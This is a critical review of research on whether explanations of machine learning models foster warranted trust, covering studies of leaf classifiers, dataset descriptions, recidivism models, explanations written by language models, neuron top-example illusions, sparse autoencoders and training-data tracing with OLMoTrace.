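In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) directly measured whether users' trust was deserved. They asked 33 employees of a US national laboratory to act as assistant botanists. A classifier named the species of a leaf, and the participant decided whether to follow its answer. The classifier was right in 20 of the 27 main trials in each condition (74%). Few people can name a leaf's species unaided, so participants needed some way to check the classifier's answer.

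In six of the eight conditions, participants saw training leaves labeled with their species. An algorithm chose these by starting from the new leaf and moving through similar training leaves until it reached other species, so the display included the predicted species and some close alternatives. The leaves appeared as photographs or as rose charts, which are circular charts of the 14 measurements the classifier used, and were arranged in a grid, a tree or a network. In the other two conditions, participants saw only the new leaf and the classifier's answer. Every participant completed all eight conditions.

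Yang and colleagues define overtrust as following a wrong answer and undertrust as rejecting a right one. Their "appropriate trust", called appropriate reliance here, is the share of decisions that avoid both. Every version of the examples raised this share and reduced overtrust. Typical values of Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, were 0.84 for the rise in appropriate reliance and −1.01 for the fall in overtrust. An effect of 0.8 or more in either direction is conventionally considered large. Photographs also reduced undertrust, but the result for rose charts was inconclusive.

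Photographs worked much better than rose charts (d = 1.90), although the charts were closer to what the classifier computed. A photograph contains details that the 14 measurements leave out. With photographs, people almost always made the right decision, probably because they could compare the new leaf with labeled ones and identify it themselves. An explanation can therefore help people decide whether to follow a prediction even if it reveals little about why the classifier made it.

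People rated the grid layout easiest to understand, but with rose charts they made better decisions using the tree layout. Yang and colleagues add that if they had measured only whether trust rose, they would have counted overtrust as a good result.

The conditions were unusually favorable. Leaves are quick to compare, and participants learned after every decision whether the classifier had been right. Someone who uses a classifier at work may wait months for such feedback or never get it. Participants could also adjust a trust meter at any time, and they made large changes to it after feedback. With photographs, they tended to lower it for wrong answers even before the feedback came, but with rose charts they did not.

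### When trust should fall

An honest account of poor training data ought to reduce trust. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) tested explanations that described a whole dataset in a question-and-answer format. The explanations covered how people had collected and labeled the data, who was in it, what it was suitable for and what problems it had.

The 27 participants ranged from beginners to people with machine learning experience, and each considered four imaginary systems. The explanations for the systems that recommended bail decisions and recognized facial expressions contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples, uneven numbers by race or gender, and known problems. The explanations for the other two systems, one for university admissions and one for recognizing speakers by voice, described fairly balanced data.

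| Median rating | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| How well the explanation conveyed the data (1–7) | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. People rated the explanations as equally informative in both cases, so they didn't rate an explanation lower for giving bad news. These results help answer the worry that evidence from training data is just a way to make people trust a system. Such evidence can also reduce trust, as it should when the model deserves less.

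However, the systems themselves may explain some of the difference in trust. The flawed data always belonged to the bail and facial expression systems, and people may be warier of software that influences bail decisions whatever data it uses. Swapping the data descriptions between the systems would have separated the two effects. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether balanced data raised trust, flawed data lowered it, or both.

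The interviews make it more likely that the data mattered. Twenty-two participants said that the contents of the explanations affected their trust. One appreciated the openness but added that "just being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". Another had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, and said they would have trusted a system more without the explanation that online workers had done it. The other five trusted the systems more simply because they were given an explanation, so they would have trusted a system trained on bad data just as much.

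It's also hard to say how far trust should have fallen. The median of 26.5 is still above the scale's midpoint of 24, despite the obvious warning signs. Anik and Bunt did not give participants any predictions to accept or reject, so the ratings can't be compared with how well the systems worked. Two-thirds of the participants said the demographic information influenced them most, but a dataset can contain equal numbers of men and women and still have wrong labels or an artifact. Three of the participants with machine learning experience wanted to know which factors the system used before judging its fairness, and they can't learn that from a description of the data.

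### Similar cases and group rates in judgments of fairness

Two of the explanations that Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested came closer to explaining features. They asked 160 online workers in the US to judge a logistic regression that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Its features were race, age, the seriousness of the charge, the number of earlier convictions and any juvenile convictions. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

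- outcome rates by group, meaning the percentage of training cases in each category, such as an age group, that had the predicted label;
- similar cases, meaning the percentage of identical training cases with the predicted label or, if there were none, the closest training case;
- the model's coefficients, drawn as rows of plus and minus signs;
- the changes to the defendant's details that would reverse the prediction.

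The outcome rates are label distributions. Half the participants judged a model trained on the original records, which were known to contain racial bias. The others judged a model trained on records that an algorithm had adjusted to reduce that bias. Everyone rated the fairness of six predictions, two of which the original model would have changed if the defendant's race had been different.

People rated the adjusted model as fairer and gave lower ratings to the predictions that depended on race. After allowing for people's existing attitudes to machine learning and to the use of race, Dodge and colleagues found that showing people similar cases led to slightly lower fairness ratings than showing them coefficients (p = 0.06) or outcome rates (p = 0.08). Neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level. A drop in ratings would show discernment only if ratings fell further for the predictions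 that deserve it.

There was some sign of this too. The gap in ratings between predictions that depended on race and those that didn't was larger when people saw similar cases than when they saw coefficients (p = 0.07). However, the predictions that depended on race were close calls, with the original model only 52% confident on average. For such cases, the percentage of identical training cases with the predicted label is low. People may have thought a prediction unfair because the evidence for it was weak, without realizing that race had decided it. The fourth explanation, which stated that a different race would have reversed the prediction, exposed the problem most clearly, but only to people who already considered it unfair to use race.

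Evidence from the training data led some participants to question that data. Nearly all the comments that did so came from people who had seen outcome rates or similar cases. One suspected that the rate for African Americans was wrong and wrote that the "data could have been biased". But another found the rate of reoffending among people with more than ten convictions "staggering" and thought it justified the prediction.

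The second reaction is risky when the records are biased. Suppose police arrest one group more readily than another for the same behavior. The records will then overstate how often that group reoffends, and the model will learn the difference. The outcome rates will appear to confirm that the model is right, but the model and the rates come from the same records, so their agreement is no evidence that the records are accurate. Checking the records requires other data, such as surveys of behavior that never led to an arrest.

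### Text that convinces without informing

Three studies from 2026 tested explanations written by language models. None used training data as evidence in its explanations, so the studies only tell us about explanations in general.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained seven models, with and without text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised reported understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and reported trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The study did not test whether people understood the charts correctly or whether the predictions deserved more trust.

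Some of the text may also have raised trust by advertising the system. The language model had instructions to explain how each chart helps users and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. For circuit boards, it wrote that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement may be a good reason to trust the system, but a person can accept the figure without learning to read the chart.

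A placebo control can help separate the effect of what a text says from the effect of having any text at all. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used one in an experiment where judges estimated the error of each forecast of a household's weekly electricity use. The judges always received the input data, the importance of each feature and the model's general accuracy. In some conditions they also received a written explanation, either of the forecast being judged or, as a placebo, of a forecast for a different week.

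| Written explanation | Correct judgments | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Confidence rose with the right explanation (p = 0.002) and perhaps with the placebo (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text drives confidence, regardless of its content. The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the effects are small and the one for the placebo is borderline. More importantly, the judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for human readers, so it remains to be tested whether people would react the same way.

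The researchers' most worrying result came from changing the data on past electricity use so that it no longer suited the season, which made the forecasts unreliable. The judges recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without written explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations described the corrupted data as though it made sense. Typical training examples could reassure people in a similar way if nothing on the screen showed that the new case was unlike any of them.

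The same control would work for contextual patterns. The mining algorithm would probably find convincing phrases even for a word like "box" that had no link to the label. Researchers could show one group of participants the phrases for such words and another group the phrases for predictive words. If trust rose equally in both groups, the phrases would be acting as a placebo.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people who had finished high school to judge whether an AI system's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were right. Half the answers were wrong, and each participant earned a bonus for correct judgments. The participants were in five groups of 25, one for each kind of text.

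| Text with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues say in their abstract that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, but their table supports this only in part. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4. The full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and the group given no explanation had the highest rate, at 47.3%.

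Arguments for and against gave the best result for wrong answers, but the evidence is weak because each percentage is based on about 100 judgments. A difference between two groups therefore has a standard error of around 7 points, about the size of the improvement. The idea is still relevant to choosing training examples, because examples from both labels also give people reasons on each side.

People's ratings of how helpful a text was were again a poor guide to whether to accept an answer. They rated one-sided arguments helpful most often, in 83% of cases. When they rated the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong.

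### Reading a correlation as a cause

People can also trust a model for a purpose it can't serve. A model that predicts salaries may correctly associate living in a penthouse with high pay, but renting a penthouse won't raise a person's salary.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations encourage this mistake. They asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted to earn more. One group considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, a rented penthouse and an office plant, without any mention of AI. A second group also learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a low salary for the friend. A third group was told the same and also received an explanation for each factor, for instance that the system would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had rented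 a penthouse.

Participants rated how strongly each factor was associated with a higher salary and whether they would recommend acting on it. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not significantly change the ratings of association (p = 0.36), but they made participants more willing to recommend acting on a factor, for example by buying an office plant (p < 0.001).

A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first but showed half of them a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. The idea for the note came from research on health warnings and on correcting misinformation. Among people who saw the note, those given explanations were no more willing to recommend action than those shown only the prediction.

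The note seems to lower recommendations indiscriminately. It did so for nearly all the factors, including some, such as education, that may well affect pay. It couldn't help people tell these factors from the penthouse. The explanations were also invented for the experiment and always implied that the factor would raise the predicted salary.

Tešić and Hahn did not test evidence from training data, but readers could make the same mistake with a label distribution. A pie chart of the pneumonia records, for example, might lead them to conclude that asthma protects people. A general warning might stop some readers from concluding this. A specific warning about intensive care would be more useful, but someone has to know the reason already, because the labels alone don't contain it.

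### Choosing flattering examples

The designer of an explanation chooses which training examples people see. Suppose a model is correct on 70% of cases like the new one, and the interface shows three similar cases with the model's predictions and the true answers. If the designer draws these at random from cases the model has not trained on, all three predictions will be right about a third of the time. If the designer leaves out the model's mistakes, all three will always be right, and the examples will give a false impression of the model's accuracy even though each one is genuine.

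This can happen without any intention to mislead. Models usually do better on their training examples than on new cases. If this model were right on 95% of its training examples, three chosen at random would make it look flawless 86% of the time. Training examples can still show where a pattern came from, but evidence of the model's accuracy should come from other cases.

Rules meant to make explanations clearer can have a similar effect. Two examples are Su and colleagues' idea of picking neighbors that match the prediction and the filter for contextual patterns. Yang and colleagues deliberately included leaves of other species and acknowledge that how they selected examples may have affected the results.

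Some designers may also prefer to leave out a dataset's problems. In an earlier round of interviews by Anik and Bunt, a participant who had built machine learning systems doubted that an explanation should list them, since people would then complain whether or not the system was fair. This is a reasonable concern about support staff's workload, but omitting the problems would remove the information most likely to reduce undeserved trust.

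A designer can make it harder to pick flattering examples by setting the selection rule before looking at them, showing the rule on the screen and letting people draw another random set. These measures don't protect against bias in the data itself.

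## Can the features inside neural networks be explained the same way?

Someone who wants to know why the word "problems" predicts a label can search the training reviews for it. A neural network also computes its own features, which have no names. Each is a number, called its activation, that varies from text to text and feeds into the network's later calculations. To explain why such a feature predicts a label, someone first has to work out what the feature is, usually by reading texts on which its activation is high. They therefore need the examples both to identify the feature and to explain its link to the label, and if they misidentify the feature, their explanation will be unreliable too.

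### Word clouds for hidden features

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) showed people the hidden features of a small text classifier and let them switch off the bad ones. Each of the classifier's 30 features scanned a text in windows of two, three or four words and took its activation from the highest-scoring phrase. The last layer worked like a logistic regression on these 30 activations instead of on words.

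For each feature, the researchers collected the highest-scoring phrases from the training texts and drew them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher activations. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". These phrases resemble contextual patterns but are more faithful to the model, since each one set the feature's activation in some training text. BART, by contrast, picked the patterns for the Amazon reviews because they sounded positive or negative. Type size doesn't show how common a phrase is, though, and the cloud doesn't show which labels the phrase came with.

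Crowdworkers said which label each cloud fitted, if any. If their answer disagreed with the weights in the last layer, the researchers could disable the feature:

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b).

Here f is the list of activations, W holds each feature's weight for each label, and softmax turns the resulting sums into probabilities. Q is a grid of ones that multiplies W entry by entry, so setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes the feature from the prediction. The researchers then retrained the last layer without that feature.

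The first experiment tested whether people could judge features from the word clouds. Classifiers were trained on only 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would overfit, and the features were ranked by their average rating from ten workers. Disabling the ten best-rated features hurt the classifier much more than disabling the middle ten, and disabling the ten worst slightly improved it. In a second task, sorting products into four categories, disabling the ten worst slightly hurt the classifier, so even those features were somewhat useful.

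Two more experiments used the clouds to repair classifiers trained on flawed data. One classifier sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, and relied partly on gender. The other distinguished posts about Christianity from those about atheism, using some of the same newsgroup data in which Ribeiro and colleagues had found "Posting". Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled about 11 features in the first classifier and 14 in the second.

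| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons and nurses: gender inequality in false positives | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeons and nurses: gender inequality in false negatives | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Religion: F1 on newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Religion: F1 on web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The religion classifier got slightly worse on posts from the same source and better on web pages, as one would expect after removing artifacts. Many of the prominent words for atheism had been names of people who posted in the newsgroup.

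With a classifier for abusive language, however, the workers' choices increased gender bias. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept these features because the phrases were abusive. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most of the measures of bias but lowered F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on another. A hidden feature that mixes two patterns can only be kept or disabled as a whole, unlike a single word in a vocabulary, which can be deleted separately.

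In *FIND*, one feature responded to "my … year old" in reviews of clothes, where the phrase often occurred in positive reviews such as "my 3 year old son loves this". Workers saw no sentiment in the phrase, so the researchers disabled the feature along with several similar ones, which modestly improved the classifier on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products. But a reader who saw the whole sentence would probably understand why the phrase predicts praise for children's clothes. When people find a feature odd, the feature may be bad, or they may just lack an explanation for it. Even a feature with a good explanation may be worth removing if the classifier will be used on other kinds of review.

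### Sparse autoencoders

A person can easily read 30 word clouds, but BERT has 768 features before its last layer, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out, and newer models have far more. A single neuron, or unit in a network, can also respond to things that seem unrelated. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) repeats, is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

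Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate such mixtures. An autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert a representation e into another list of numbers z and then rebuild e from it. A sparse one may use only a few entries of z at a time. In one common version,

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂)) and ê = W₂z + b₃,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, ReLU sets any negative entries to zero, and training makes ê as close to e as possible. The list z may have thousands of entries, but each text has to make do with k of them. This favors entries that stand for one recognizable property, since most texts have only a few of all the properties that a text could have. Each entry of z is then a feature.

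Interfaces for browsing these features often show the texts that activate a feature most strongly, a histogram of its activations, and the output words it makes a language model more likely to produce. Each of these roughly corresponds to one of the tools for explaining words.

| Display | Counterpart for a word | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the highest activations | Exemplars | They are extreme cases, not a random sample |
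| Highlighted words in those texts | Contextual patterns | They need not make the link to any label clear |
| Histogram of activations | Number of reviews that contain the word | A word is present or absent, but an activation can be weak |
| Output words that the feature promotes | Label distribution | They come from the model's weights, not from counts |

The last difference is the most important for explaining a feature. A language model predicts the next word, so the next word serves as the label. Like a coefficient, a list of the words a feature promotes shows which way the feature pushes the model, but that push is what needs explaining. The counterpart of a label distribution would be a count of the words that come next in training passages where the feature is active. If a feature promotes "Paris", the count would show how often "Paris" actually came next.

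The texts shown for a feature may not come from the model's training data. Anyone without access to that data can run the model on another collection of texts and show the ones that activate the feature most strongly. These examples can reveal what the feature responds to, but not which training texts the model learned it from.

The words a feature promotes in the model's output can still identify the feature when the texts that activate it look unrelated. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that promotes "John" both in the context of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in that of the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when the neuron is active didn't mention John.

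### When the top examples mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that convincing examples can give the wrong idea of a feature. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and read the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a dataset of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Anyone who saw only these sentences would have concluded that the neuron responds to song titles.

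In a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron described historical events and began with dates. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases, though the model was the same. The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets.

They also compared neurons with random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons. There is no reason to expect such a mixture to stand for anything. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw.

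| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so a pattern among a neuron's top examples is poor evidence that the network uses the neuron to represent that pattern. Comparison with random directions works much like the placebo explanations described earlier, and it would be a sensible control for any display of top examples.

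Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The datasets contain very different kinds of sentence, which BERT represents in separate regions. Within a dataset, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbors and have something in common. People are also good at finding patterns, and some annotators reported nearly three times as many per set as others.

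Despite the illusion, some neurons did track the same words in all four datasets. The researchers sorted the sentences in each dataset by activation, split them into fifths, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Chance alone would produce such a trend in a given dataset for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. The trend appeared for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset and for 1.9% in all four, which is far more than chance would produce. But most of the patterns that held in one dataset did not hold in all of them.

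How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If a classifier will only ever see Quora questions, it may be enough to know what neuron 221 responds to in them. The word "minutes" also has different typical uses in reviews of car and pet products, but a reader can see that both sets of examples are about the same word. With a hidden feature, the reader has only the examples to identify it by, so someone who knows neuron 221 only from Quora would be badly wrong about what it does in a novel.

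### Sampling weak activations and other datasets

Suppose, in an invented example, that a feature is active on 2,000 texts, of which only 300 concern songs, but its top ten texts are all questions about songs. The label "questions about songs" would fit the top ten but not the 1,700 texts about other things. To catch this error, someone has to look at texts from the whole range of activations.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical automated procedure. A language model receives a small sample of texts from across the feature's range of activations and writes a short description of the feature. A model that sees only this description and a new text then predicts which words will activate the feature. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a description that fits only the extreme cases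 should score poorly.

This procedure can fix the first problem but not the second. If all the texts come from Quora, sampling both weak and strong activations still shows only how the feature behaves on Quora text. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing each interpretation on several datasets. For a classifier, it would make sense to include the training data, which can show how the feature came to matter, and texts from wherever people will use the classifier.

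The scores also come from language models. A high score means that a language model can use the description to predict activations, but it doesn't show whether a person who reads the description understands the feature. *FIND* came closer to testing that, because people judged the word clouds and the researchers measured the effect of acting on those judgments.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

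*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If that is right, a neuron's top examples should be misleading less often, because there would usually be only one main job to identify.

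Cammarata calls the figures preliminary and says they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one treats as a single thing. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one job or several. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

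A technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer evidence from a related model. It found that most neurons had either one group of uses or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some mixed several. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that the strong activations shown in displays of top examples are also the ones that matter.

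However, many activations count as strong. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its effect when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values. Over a million words of text, that would be about 60,000 activations, so a display of 20 texts could easily miss some of the neuron's important uses. The written descriptions by Tigges and colleagues predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the passages used for comparison were random text. A description as vague as "music" could pass that test for a neuron that responds only to questions about song lyrics.

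The Anthropic result is slightly different because Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but the texts that activate a neuron may still differ. The "John" neuron promotes one word, but its top examples in a collection of sermons would suggest the Gospels, and those in a computer security forum would suggest passwords. Either set alone would recreate the illusion, and knowing which word the neuron promotes would correct it.

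These results also don't overturn the finding about BERT, because Bolukbasi and colleagues used the numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence, while the newer studies concern units inside the layers of much larger models. The direct test would be to take neurons that supposedly have a single function, collect their top examples from several very different datasets, and ask people who don't know which dataset each example came from whether the examples have the same thing in common.

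Even if most neurons are easy to explain, a single prediction may involve too many for anyone to read examples for each one. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models need on each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

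People with a particular question can start with a few neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked neurons by their top passages, descriptions and promoted words, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Top examples evidently contain enough information to choose useful neurons, even if they can't fully describe those neurons.

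### Linking hidden features to labels

Once a feature's activations are available for every text, they work like tags, as *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* puts it. Counting the labels of the texts that have a tag then gives the feature's label distribution, even if the feature has no name.

In 2025, Movva, Peng and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this idea into a method called HypotheSAEs. It looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, such as a restaurant's rating or the number of clicks on a headline:

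1. Train a sparse autoencoder on representations of the texts, without using the labels.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the label from the features, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Adjust the penalty until the desired number of features remains.
3. For each remaining feature, show a language model ten texts with high activations and ten with low ones, and ask what the first group has that the second lacks. Repeat this several times and keep the description that best separates 100 new texts of each kind.

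In the third step, the language model compares texts by activation rather than by label. This is an advantage over asking it for the habit behind a list of words that predict fake reviews, because there it was given the label and could make up a reason to fit. The low-activation texts are ones on which the feature is still weakly active, so a description that fits strong and weak cases equally well will fail.

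A good description of a feature is useful here only if it predicts the label too. Movva and colleagues measure this with a separation score,

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|,

where Z is 1 if the feature is active. If Y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, S is the difference in positive share between reviews with the feature and reviews without it. They define the same score for Ẑ, which is 1 if the text fits the description, and prove that

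|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)}.

Recall and precision here measure how well the description picks out the texts on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of reviews and has a separation score of 0.40, and its description has a precision of 90% and a recall of 80% (these numbers are also invented). The right-hand side is 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.21, so even this mostly accurate description could score as low as 0.19, about half the feature's score. This is the worst case, but it's a good reason to measure the description's score directly on new texts.

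The researchers did that for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of 60 descriptions, 45 were significantly related to the outcome, compared with at most 24 for any of the three other methods they tried. Headlines that mention surprise or shock got more clicks, and those with a question for the reader got fewer. Restaurant reviews that mention plans to return had higher ratings, and those that mention food safety problems had lower ones.

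Most of these are easy to believe, partly because the method names a whole idea rather than a single word. Readers can see why food poisoning lowers a rating without a training example. But the method, like a pie chart, can't explain why questions discourage clicks. The headline data came from an experiment in which the website Upworthy randomly showed users different headlines for the same article, so the choice of headline did cause the difference in clicks. Two headlines differ in many ways, though, so something other than the question may have caused the difference.

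The descriptions can also have the "great price" problem, in which a word's link to a label depends on what else is in the text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this by letting researchers control for other variables when they select features. For restaurant reviews, these might include the type of restaurant.

HypotheSAEs explains the data, not any existing classifier. Its features come from a general model for representing text, and a sentiment classifier trained on the same reviews might use quite different ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones, which fits their use in HypotheSAEs. Explaining the features also explains a classifier only if the classifier makes its predictions from them. *Building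 Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* uses such a classifier to detect AI-written text.

### Tracing a language model's output to its training text

Another approach searches the training data for wording from the model's output instead of examining the model's features. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data is public. For the largest OLMo model it covers, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

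To make the search fast, an index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of what follows it. Finding a passage is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each starting point in the response, the longest match must be right next to the place where the response itself would go in the list. The tool then narrows down the results:

1. Keep only matches that are not part of a longer match and don't run past the end of a sentence.
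2. Rank these by how improbable they would be if each token occurred independently, which favors long passages with rare words. Keep a number equal to 5% of the response's tokens, or about 23 matches for a response of 458.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, the keyword search mentioned earlier, by how well they fit the user's question and the whole response.

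The first three steps took an average of 4.5 seconds across 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens. The result is a kind of concordance for the response. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found the same words in training documents, some with links to the original web pages. In another, OLMo solved a competition math problem, and its calculation 10! / (4!(10 − 4)!) = 210 appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

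The match doesn't establish that the model memorized the step. *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, a guide from HKUST Library, cites such a match as a reason to think the model "could have easily learned it through memorization". That is possible, but the model may instead have learned the formula from thousands of other problems and produced the same line because it is the standard way to write the answer. Liu and colleagues expect documents with matching text to be influential, but they warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true.

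A document's influence depends on how the response would have differed without it. If a thousand pages contain the sentence about the Space Needle, removing one would probably change nothing, so the page on the screen may have almost no influence of its own. A page that gives the same fact in other words, or in French, could also have taught the model the date, but a search for exact matches would not find it. Ranking by BM25 doesn't help, because it only measures whether a document is on the same subject.

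When Liu and colleagues tested the ranking, they too measured relevance rather than influence. In a test with an earlier version of the settings, a human expert scored documents from 0 to 3, and the average was 1.90 for the top document and 1.43 for the top five. So even the top document was often only partly relevant.

The decisive test would be to remove every document that contains the passage, retrain the model and see whether it still writes the passage. For a model of this size, that would be extremely expensive. A cheaper check would be to run the same search on text that people wrote after the training data ends, which would show how surprising a match is. If that text matched the training data about as often and at the same length as the model's output does, most matches would just reflect how much people repeat one another. If the model's matches were much longer, copying would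 be a better explanation.
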